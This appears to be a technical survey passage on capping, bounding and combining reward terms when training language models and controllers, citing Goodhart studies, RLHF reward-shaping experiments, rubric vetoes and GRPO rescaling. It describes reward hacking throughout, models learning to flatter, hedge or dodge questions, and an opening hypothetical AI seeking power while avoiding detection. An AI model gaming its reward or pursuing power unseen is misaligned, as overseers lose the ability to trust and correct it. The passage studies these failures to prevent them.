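A more serious danger comes from the AI's other motives. Suppose 90% of its motivation is to score well and 10% is to gain power. If developers promise it the top score either way, its desire to score well only gives it a reason to avoid options that risk getting caught, and its desire for power decides among the rest. If the other 10% were a desire to help, the same promise would make the AI more helpful. Satisfying the large motive protects the small one in both cases, so developers need to know what the small one is before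 they make the promise.

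## What does a cap do when one term is a faulty proxy?

Designers often can't score what they want, so they score a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for it. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training were a proxy for good answers. A proxy can mistakenly give a bad answer a high score, and it can also leave out something the designer cares about. A cap limits how much reward an answer can gain from a mistaken score, but it does much less to make up for what the proxy leaves out.

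### Error in a capped term

Suppose option A has a true value of 1 and the proxy measures it correctly. Option B has a true value of 0, but an error adds 50 to its score. With a cap of 2, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so the proxy still ranks B first, but by 1 point instead of 49. If a second term favours A by 1.5 points, A wins overall, whereas without the cap B would have won by 47.5.

Capping never reverses an order, so no cap can make the proxy rank A above B. A cap of 1 makes them tie on the proxy, so the second term determines the ranking, even if it is only 0.01 higher for A. But a third option with a true value of 2 would also tie with A on the proxy.

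Smith and colleagues give this as a reason not to let any objective dominate. If none does, no single measure comes under too much pressure. They add that the measures should be somewhat uncorrelated. If the second term in the example came from a model trained on the same faulty ratings, it might favour B too, and the cap wouldn't help.

A hard cap also removes the incentive to look for ever larger errors in the proxy, because all scores above the cap count the same. A saturating function keeps options in their original order, so if the proxy is the only term, an agent that can find the highest-scoring option will choose the same one with or without the function, even if that option's high score comes from an error.

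### Rare, very large errors

The need for a cap depends on how common very large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. If the chance of exceeding t is 1/t², one response in 10,000 has an error above 100, compared with fewer than one in 10⁴³ if the chance is e^(−t).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies faulty proxy rewards in language models. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the original model's. They hope this will keep the model where the proxy is reliable.

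When errors are heavy-tailed, training may raise the average score substantially with little KL divergence. Under the 1/t² curve, one response in a million has an error above 1,000. If training raises that share to 1% and leaves the other 99% of responses as they were, the average score rises by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Aiming for errors above a million requires even less divergence, since one such response in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00015. Under the exponential curve, either strategy would produce a divergence of about 10.

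Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no penalty but are no more useful than the original model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. They find a similar contrast, under slightly stronger assumptions, for an agent that picks a random response scoring above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold.

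The error must also be independent of true value. In one of their examples, errors are light-tailed and average zero, but they occur only in responses with a true value between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come almost entirely from those responses, so raising the threshold eventually stops improving true value.

Capping the score of each response prevents the heavy-tailed failure. If scores run from 0 to 10, errors in 1% of responses can add at most 0.1 to the average. Capping only the average doesn't work, because a few responses with enormous errors can bring it to the cap with almost no penalty, and the model then gains nothing by improving the rest. Kwa and colleagues conclude that all nearly optimal models would have almost no true value in that case.

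A cap can also introduce an error when the extreme values are real. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both exceeded the cap.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which are models trained to predict people's ratings. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with unusually high scores found some, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and earlier experiments had found that optimising a reward model too hard makes responses worse. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because the errors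 depend on true value.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with some heavy-tailed errors a proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a case where the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. In one version, options have an average true value of 1. Those with a proxy score above 4 average about 1.8, those above 10 about 0.14, and those above 100 only 0.0001. A hard cap at 4 would work well here, because all options scoring above 4 would tie, and an agent that chose among them at random would get about 1.8 on average. But the designer could find this level only by measuring true value another way.

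### Bounded rewards against reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the designer wanted. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether bounding a single learned reward reduces reward hacking. Their method subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the model's response and applies 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to the difference. A difference of 0 becomes 0.5, a difference of 2 becomes 0.88, and a difference of 5 becomes 0.993. Raising the difference from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007.

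They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and had another model compare its answers from before and after this training. The table shows the trained model's win rate after one pass through the data, adjusted for answer length. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
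| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Fu and colleagues' bounded function | 70.8% |

Without a bound, the reward model's score kept rising while the answers became useless. Asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, one model produced a string of technical words and phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. The clipped reward probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the ceiling rose as scores rose during training. When Fu and colleagues used a fixed ceiling instead, lower ceilings gave better results.

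The bounded function preserves the order of responses, so it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes, but it reduces the gain from very high scores relative to the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues also emphasise stability, since their main training method uses a second network to predict rewards, and extreme rewards are harder to predict. They found that the reward model's preferences matched the outside judge's until it gave a response more than about an 80% chance of beating the reference, above which its confidence was a poor guide to the judge's preferences.

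Bounding the reward helped, but so did averaging the weights of five reward models, which gave a win rate of 60.7%. A log-sigmoid transform, which has an upper limit but no lower one, gave 47.6%. After a second pass through the data, win rates fell for the averaged reward model and the 0-to-1 rescaling but stayed high for the bounded function.

The benefit was smaller in other settings. With GRPO, a common training method that needs no second network, Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under the original reward and to about 62% under the bounded one. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse under either reward and finished slightly higher with the original one, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues also report that the bounded reward did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main advantage was that a developer could stop training somewhat late and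 still have a good model.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, tested clipping on a reward with a known flaw. They trained reward models on pairs of responses. Most pairs trained the model to prefer correct answers, but the rest trained it to prefer hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the pairs were about hedging, but failed disastrously when 20% were. The reward model outputs one number for correctness and hedging together, so a clip can't limit one without limiting the other.

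Their own method sorts responses into groups with similar scores and gives every response in a group the same reward. This creates ties at every level, whereas a hard cap creates them only at the top. Grouping is needed because a reward model can give correct answers very different scores. For a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model scored correct names from −1.3 to −19.3 and a wrong name at −18.8, above the lowest correct one. With grouping, models hedged less and stayed accurate. In 24 comparisons using ordinary reward models, grouping was clearly better in ten and never clearly worse, although all 24 used the same base model. But grouping can't correct an error as large as the one that put a wrong name above a right one.

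### When the small term is the proxy

A cap on a large term protects a small term even when the small term is a faulty proxy. Suppose a safety term gives 30 points to any answer containing a warning, and the task term is capped at 20. A useless answer with a warning then scores 30, while an excellent, harmless answer without one scores 20. The agent can never raise its score by dropping the warning, whether or not the warning makes anyone safer. Without the cap, a good enough answer could have outscored the useless one.

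The designer can instead cap the term that may be a faulty proxy. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) puts a fixed cap on a bonus for varied reasoning, which is meant to help a model explore, and gives the bonus only to correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the bonus is at most 0.2, a correct answer gets between 1 and 1.2, and a wrong answer gets nothing however unusual its reasoning.

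A cap on the main term can also let a faulty small term determine what the model learns. Once every sampled response has reached the task cap, the task reward no longer affects their relative advantages, and only the other terms do. If one of those is a small bonus that favours flattery, the model learns to flatter, even though the bonus was too small to matter while responses still differed on the task.

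If no other term differs, the model learns nothing. The extreme case is a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is flat everywhere except at the boundary. *PAPO* (2026) reports that with such a reward, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B was training. In the hardest run described in the guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), 70% of training steps carried no signal. Some groups of responses were all correct and others all wrong, and both look like the same plateau on a graph of average reward. The guide recommends partial credit, so that a wrong answer can still improve.

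Partial credit does not help when every response in a group deserves full marks. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) found that adding plausible wrong answers for comparison was a more reliable remedy for such groups than changing the reward statistics. A designer who caps a term may therefore need to add new examples for the model to keep learning from that term.

### When the score leaves something out

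Another term can sometimes outweigh the error in a faulty one, but if the reward omits a quantity, no term represents it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this omission with an agent that divides limited resources among several attributes of the world. People value all the attributes, but the agent's score includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that 100 than the last. The designers score only revenue and engagement. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard.

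Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the agent starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. This uses the whole resource and gives a utility of 16. As the agent shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The agent continues until revenue and engagement are each at 7.07 and the other two are at zero, by which point utility has fallen to 14.1.

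Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result, assuming roughly that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. They show that optimising any fixed score that always rises with the attributes it includes will eventually push true utility below any chosen level, if an attribute the score omits can fall low enough.

A saturating function still always rises, so the theorem covers it. If the designers score revenue and engagement by 1 − e^(−x), the agent still takes everything from diversity and well-being, because it gets no points for them and even a tiny gain in revenue or engagement is worth something. Saturation protected safety in the earlier calculations because the next unit of effort could earn more there, but here effort spent on diversity or well-being earns nothing.

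A hard cap does stop the agent, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The table shows the final utility when revenue and engagement have the same cap, for an agent that reduces the missing attributes only when it needs their resources, and then takes equally from both. The second column uses the starting point above, and the third starts with all four attributes at 1, which leaves most of the resource unused.

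| Cap on each scored attribute | Missing attributes start at 7 | Missing attributes start at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 14 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 8 |

When diversity and well-being start high, a cap of 5 produces the best possible outcome, because it stops the agent from taking more from them. When they start low, the same cap leaves 48 of the 100 units of resource unspent. Spending those units on diversity and well-being would raise utility from 12 to 20, but the agent would earn no points for it. The agent would also lose no points by neglecting both attributes until they reached zero, so it could do that if it were slightly more convenient, and utility would then be 10.

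Capping is more useful when the neglected attribute is already in the score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent rewarded for meals served and for customer satisfaction. Under some trade-offs, its best plan is to buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. A hard cap on the reward for meals would make it spend the rest of the budget on satisfaction. The cap wouldn't protect attributes missing from the score, such as paying suppliers on time.

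Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider requiring the agent to leave the attributes missing from its score unchanged, which is what impact penalties attempt. They also consider updating the score as the world changes. At the first starting point, a unit of resource spent on revenue or engagement adds about seven times as much utility as one spent on diversity or well-being, so scoring only revenue and engagement is reasonable at first. When all four reach 5, the returns are equal and the designers should stop the agent. A cap of 5 has the same effect, but the designers would have to know the right number before they started. Updating works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its score.

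Limiting the agent's abilities may also help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the agent's abilities are limited enough, even a proxy containing little information can lead to a better outcome than the present state.

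In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) updated the score during training. Every five steps, a language model checked a sample of responses for recurring flaws that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add a penalty for one of them. Each penalty subtracted 0.5 points from any response with that flaw.

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story from a creative-writing model contained the word "galactic". With updating, the "Okay" habit spread as before until a penalty explicitly targeted it. Late in training, models with the penalties scored higher on separate tests, with 3.84 versus 3.39 for counselling and 60.8 versus 56.0 for creative writing.

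The most common habits became rarer but never disappeared. This may be because a fixed penalty of 0.5 deters a habit only where the habit raises the reward model's score by less than 0.5, and Baldo and colleagues did not cap that score.

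## Which ways of combining reward scores have worked in training?

In language model training, reward terms usually come from reward models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty on KL divergence.

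Most such reward models use the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the chance that people prefer the first is σ(r₁ − r₂). Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which Fu and colleagues also used to bound rewards. The predicted chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

Developers who want answers to be both helpful and safe can train a reward model for each quality, but they then need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose response A scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and response B scores 0.50 for each.

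| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.05 | 1.00 | A |
| Sum, with each score capped at 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
| Product | 0.095 | 0.25 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

The rules also reward different improvements. Starting from A, an extra 0.01 of helpfulness adds 0.01 to the plain sum, 0.001 to the product and nothing to the minimum. An extra 0.01 of safety adds about 0.01 under all three. The product and the minimum therefore reward almost only improvements to A's safety. The minimum can give too much weight to the lowest score, since it ranks B above a response with 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.49 for safety.

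### Adding log-sigmoids

Another option is to transform each score and then add. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transform from a statement of what training should achieve. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the derivation has four steps:

- If training maximises the average of some utility u minus the KL divergence, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^u.
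- The goal is a model that writes what the original model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, each response's probability should then be proportional to its original probability times p, the chance that it is good.
- The two agree if e^u = p, so u should be log p.
- A response counts as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model that chance is σ(r − r_ref), so u = log σ(r − r_ref).

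This function can't exceed 0, because p can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit, because log p falls without end as p approaches 0. A response 5 points above the reference gets −0.007, one with the same reward as the reference gets −0.69, and one 5 points below gets −5.007. Extra reward therefore adds almost no utility when a response is already far above the reference, but each point of reward lost far below it lowers utility by almost a full point.

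Adding two of these terms gives log p₁ + log p₂, which equals log(p₁p₂). If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, p₁p₂ is the chance that the response is good on both, so the sum of the transformed scores ranks responses by that chance. Without independence, p₁p₂ is an approximation. For example, if both chances are 50%, the product is 25%, but the true chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

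Wang and colleagues compare a response with a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. Both have the same total raw score, but adding the transformed scores makes training favour the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8. The transform also reduces the reward for tiny improvements. When a response's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, the raw score makes it ten times as likely relative to the original model, compared with only 1.01 times for the transformed score.

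The upper limit keeps large gains in one term from outweighing another. A response that is level with the reference on both properties has a 25% chance of being good on both. If its chance of being harmless enough falls below 25%, no improvement in helpfulness can make up for the drop, because the helpfulness factor can't exceed 1. But the rule protects whichever term is lower, which may not be harmlessness. A response that is 99% likely to be harmless enough but only 0.1% likely to be helpful enough scores lower than one with chances of 1% and 90%.

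To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A response counted as a success if it beat the original model's median on both. The transformed sum had more successes than the best of nine weighted sums at every level of KL divergence from the original model. The gap was widest when the model had moved far from the original, because the raw scores then led to reward hacking. But the transformed sum also did better at picking the best of up to 191 responses from the original model, where there is little reward hacking. Better balance between the terms therefore probably explains part of the gain.

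The method depends on a sensible reference. When training for harmlessness alone, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the original model's responses to each prompt. Replacing the helpfulness reference with a constant 0 made the results worse than leaving the scores untransformed. A score of 0 has no fixed meaning under the Bradley-Terry model, so for some prompts the curve may flatten before the response is any good. The references also serve in place of weights, since a lower reference for one property makes it saturate sooner and shifts training towards the other.

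### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their transform for its shape instead of deriving it from a goal. Their *Inada Reward Transformation*, named after the Inada conditions, is

IRT(r) = ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) if r > τ

IRT(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ.

Here τ is the lowest acceptable reward, and β sets how steep the line is below it. Above τ, the function follows the curve from economics, with γ setting how much it bends. The curve is shifted so that it starts at zero with a slope of 1 and meets the line at τ.

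The best settings in the search were τ = 0, γ = 1 and β = 2. With these settings, the upper part is ln(r + 1), which has no cap. A harmlessness reward of 3 counts as 1.39, and a reward of −3 counts as −6.

In one experiment, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, was trained on the transformed harmlessness reward plus the untransformed helpfulness reward, and compared with a model trained on the plain sum. A larger Gemma model judged the responses. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

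The model trained on the plain sum learned some strange habits. For example, when a user asked about hot dog toppings, it wished them a great day and added that it was not a doctor. The other model suggested trying the sauce with onions and garlic powder.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues then removed each half of the transform in turn.

| Version | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness ties |
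|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts (γ = 1, β = 2) | 75% | 52% | 55% |
| No flattening above the threshold (γ = 0, β = 2) | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| No steeper penalty below it (γ = 1, β = 1) | 88% | 7% | 82% |

Most of the benefit in this experiment came from the steeper penalty, which has nothing to do with diminishing returns or caps. Without it, the average of the two win rates fell from 63.5% to 47.5%, because the model dodged questions so often that it was hardly ever more helpful than the plain-sum model. Without the flattening, the average fell only to 62.5%.

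With β = 1, the transform leaves low harmlessness rewards unchanged and shrinks high ones, which should weaken the incentive to be harmless relative to the incentive to be helpful. Instead, the model became so evasive that it was almost entirely unhelpful, and the formula doesn't explain why. Repeated training runs would help show whether the reward reliably causes this or whether it happened by chance in one run. The models were also very small by current standards.

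### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI multiplied reward scores together when training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI had previously trained its models to either comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to wording. The earlier model o3 answered in full when a user asked in neutral terms for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

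The new reward is h × s, where both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h is higher when a response does what the user asked, explains a refusal well, or suggests a safe alternative.

That second kind of credit matters because a product gives bare refusals low scores. A bare refusal with h = 0.05 and s = 1 scores 0.05, less than response A's 0.095, even though A is nearly as unsafe as possible. In general, a perfectly safe response with helpfulness h outscores every response whose safety is below h, because the cap keeps the other response's helpfulness from exceeding 1. If a refusal includes useful alternatives and its helpfulness rises to 0.4, it outscores every response with safety below 0.4.

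Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the responses from the model with the new training as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%, with the rest tied. The new model's share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower. In automatic grading on a larger set, it failed slightly more often on malicious requests, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly less serious.

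These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying is better than adding. The method was compared with refusal training, and it also changed the worked examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning.

### The Llama 2 switch

In 2023, Meta trained the chat version of its Llama 2 model with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as likely to elicit unsafe answers or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

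On an ordinary prompt, A's reward would be its safety score of 0.10 and B's would be its helpfulness score of 0.50, so B would win. While a response's safety score is below the threshold, more helpfulness doesn't raise its reward. If A's safety score rose to 0.16, its reward would jump to 0.95, and raising its safety score further would add nothing. Crossing the threshold can also lower the reward. If a response has a helpfulness score of 0.05, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers its reward from 0.14 to 0.05.

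### Rubrics and vetoes

For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly replace a single overall score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) classify criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid. Under these instructions, a response that omits an essential criterion is invalid.

With a weighted sum, a response that misses the most heavily weighted criterion can still outscore one that meets it. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the standard reward adds the weights of all the criteria a response meets, subtracts penalties, divides by the total of the positive weights, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five easier criteria. A response that meets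 all five easier criteria but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 10/15, or 0.67. A response that tells the user to call an ambulance but meets only two of the easier criteria scores 9/15, or 0.60.

The clip doesn't help. Its upper limit never takes effect, because no response can earn more than the total of the positive weights. Its lower limit can do harm. If a response earns 2 points and loses 5 for a dangerous suggestion, it scores 0, and a second dangerous suggestion doesn't lower the score any further.

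Several methods instead use a *veto*, which sets the reward to zero whenever a response fails a critical check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the weighted sum becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by pass-or-fail checks meant to catch responses that game the rubric. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images faithfully, a response that falls into a listed pitfall also loses the credit for a correct final answer.

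With a veto, the response that leaves out the ambulance scores 0 however many easy criteria it meets. But a model in training maximises its average reward, so it may still risk failing the check. If one way of answering always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.9 when it passes the check and 0 when it fails, the second has the higher average as long as it fails less than a third of the time.

Vetoes also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a rubric has ten essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails a response on each one 5% of the time, about 40% of perfect responses get no reward, assuming the mistakes are independent. If every response in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group.

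*RuACT* (2026) measured how often individual criteria give no signal. During training of Qwen3-4B on medical questions, about 25% of question-criterion pairs were *unreachable*, meaning that no sampled response met the criterion. Another 36% were *saturated*, meaning that every response met it. Since all the responses tie in these cases, changing the criterion's weight doesn't help.

For the unreachable criteria, the researchers stated the requirement in the prompt, which raised the share of responses meeting it from about 1% to 91%. They then trained the model to imitate such a response only if it outscored all the ordinary ones, so that the model wouldn't learn to meet the new criterion by doing worse on others. They split each saturated criterion into narrower ones that shared its weight. The method did better than plain GRPO and reweighting on four medical and scientific benchmarks.

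A rubric also doesn't protect abilities it doesn't score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview, a model trained on rubrics, did better than its base model on several tests of open-ended writing but worse at following precise instructions. The comparison can't show which part of the training caused this.

### Clipping each criterion

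A judge can also give each criterion a graded score, such as the log of its probability for "yes" minus the log of its probability for "no". These scores vary much more for some criteria than for others, so one very confident judgment can outweigh several correct ones. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) limit this in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* by clipping every criterion's score to the same range before averaging.

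The method sets a separate clipping range for each group of responses to a prompt. It sorts all the scores in the group, splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores lie as close as possible to their cluster's median, and clips every score to the range between the two medians. Suppose response X meets two of three criteria and scores 8, 8 and −10, while response Y meets only the third and scores −5, −5 and 30. The raw totals are 6 for X and 20 for Y. The cluster medians are −5 and 8, so after clipping, X totals 11 and Y totals −2.

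The table gives results for groups of six responses, each judged on 16 criteria. It also gives writing test scores after the researchers trained Mistral-7B on each reward. The model scored 43.3 on that test before training.

| Score for each criterion | Groups ranked perfectly, Mistral-7B as judge | Groups ranked perfectly, Qwen3.6-27B as judge | Writing score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 14.9% | 37.0% | 45.8 |
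| Yes or no | 2.3% | 17.2% | – |
| Probability of "yes" | 13.5% | 36.1% | 48.5 |
| Clipped to the group's range | 16.1% | 42.1% | 52.2 |

The probability of "yes" is also bounded, but it flattens too early. In one group it pushed 23 of 24 scores close to 0 or 1, which removed most of the differences between responses. A range fitted to the group keeps more of those differences.

The training result is the most persuasive because it held across three runs and only the treatment of the scores differed. The evidence on ranking is more mixed. On the training questions of a second dataset, clipping raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral-7B as judge, but only from 84.9% to 85.4% with Qwen3.6-27B. On that dataset's test questions, with Qwen3.6-27B as judge and equal weights, the share was slightly lower with clipping (81.0%) than with raw scores (81.6%).

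In Fu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, clipping with moving limits failed completely. They clipped one overall score that kept rising during training, whereas Fan and colleagues clip many separate judgments, which may be why moving limits did less damage in Fan and colleagues' work. The drawback of Fan and colleagues' method is that an extreme failure counts no more than an ordinary one. For example, a catastrophically unsafe answer can lose no more on a safety criterion than it would for failing a style criterion with the same weight.

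### Rewarding the weakest component

Engineers who train controllers for machines also have to combine many reward terms. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes training a controller for a simulated tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The controller has to increase the plasma's current, density and size, then pull the plasma off the inner wall and keep it in the right shape.

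Each reward component is 1/(1 + (d/c)²), where d is the distance from the target and c is the distance at which the component equals one half. All components therefore lie between 0 and 1. The controller's reward is a *smooth minimum* of the components, a weighted average in which a component with value r gets a weight proportional to e^(−5r), so the lowest components count most. With this rule, response A from the earlier example would score 0.11 and B would score 0.50.

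Adishchev and colleagues chose this rule because a plain weighted sum lets a controller trade one objective for another. In 1,024 test scenarios, the controller got the plasma off the wall in 86% and was still keeping it off at the end in 58%. Most failures came at high currents, which may not be physically achievable in this setup. The results show that a smooth minimum can work, but not whether it works better than a weighted sum, because the researchers didn't report a comparison.

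The formula can also lower the combined score when a component improves. If safety stays at 0.10 and helpfulness rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the score falls from 0.15 to 0.11, because the weight on helpfulness shrinks faster than its value grows. Raising any component that is already more than 0.2 above the combined score has this effect. With an exact minimum, the score in this example would stay at 0.10.

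Once the plasma had left the wall, the controller received an extra 1 point at every step, added outside the smooth minimum. The smooth minimum can't exceed 1, so no loss on the components inside it could outweigh this bonus. The researchers wanted a strong incentive and accepted some short deviations from the targets. As a result, the controller stretched the plasma much faster than the targets specified, and only the rules for ending an episode early still limited it.

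### When breaking a limit makes penalties cheaper

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) describes training a simulated four-legged robot to walk across lunar terrain and place its arm precisely. The main reward multiplies three scores, for the arm's position, the arm's orientation and how close the body is to the target. The closeness score stops rising once the body is near enough, so from then on only the arm's accuracy can increase the main reward. Without that cap, the robot would keep moving towards the target until its arm had no room to reach it properly.

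The robot also has limits on things such as joint speed and impact force. When it exceeds one, the training method multiplies the whole reward, and all later rewards, by 1 − δ, where δ grows from 0 to 1 with the size of the worst violation. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that this also shrinks the penalties included in the reward. If the robot earns 5 points for the task and loses 2 for using power, a violation with δ = 0.5 halves the power penalty to 1, and at δ = 1 the penalty disappears. The movements that break limits tend to use a lot of power, so the method weakens the power penalty when the robot is likely to be using a lot of it.

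The task reward shrinks by the same factor, so this violation still lowers the total, from 3 to 1.5. Breaking a limit raises the total only if penalties exceed the task reward. For example, a robot that earns 1 point and loses 3 has a total of −2. A violation with δ = 0.5 raises that to −1, and one with δ = 1 raises it to 0 and also removes all later losses. Negative totals are quite possible early in training, when a robot is bad at its task and moves wastefully.

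They solve this by replacing every penalty with a bounded reward for good behaviour. For power use, they add a term proportional to e^(−P/m), where P is the power used and m is a constant. The term is largest when the robot uses no power and approaches zero as power increases. The total can then never be negative, so scaling it down can never help the robot. However, bounded rewards deter extreme behaviour less than penalties do. When P is five times m, the robot has already lost 99.3% of the power term, so using more power can lose it at most the remaining 0.7%.

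## Is rescaling the terms a better protection than capping them?

Two terms with the same cap can still affect what a model learns by very different amounts, because one may vary much more than the other among the sampled responses. A designer can instead rescale the terms so that they vary by similar amounts before adding them.

Researchers have mostly tested this with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a training method introduced by a DeepSeek team in 2024. For each response sampled for a prompt, GRPO calculates

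advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures the spread of the scores. A response that scores one standard deviation above the mean has an advantage of 1. Suppose the model writes four responses, and correctness and safety are both scored from 0 to 1.

| Response | Correctness | Safety | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1 |
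| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 |

The sums have a mean of 1.45 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Correctness alone would produce the same advantages, so safety has no effect on them, even though both terms are capped at 1. Safety differs by only 0.1 among these responses, while correctness differs by 1.

Lowering the cap on correctness makes no difference until the cap is very low. With a cap of 0.2, the sums are 1.1 and 1.0, and dividing by their smaller spread brings the advantages back to +1 and −1. At a cap of 0.1 all four responses tie, and below that the safety score alone determines the ranking. To choose the right cap, the designer would have to know how much the safety scores vary in each group.

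### Rescaling each term before adding

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) subtracts each term's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the terms. In the example, correctness becomes +1, −1, +1, −1 and safety becomes −1, +1, −1, +1. With equal weights, all four responses tie and the model learns nothing from this group. But if either term has a slightly larger weight, the responses that score higher on that term win, as a designer might expect.

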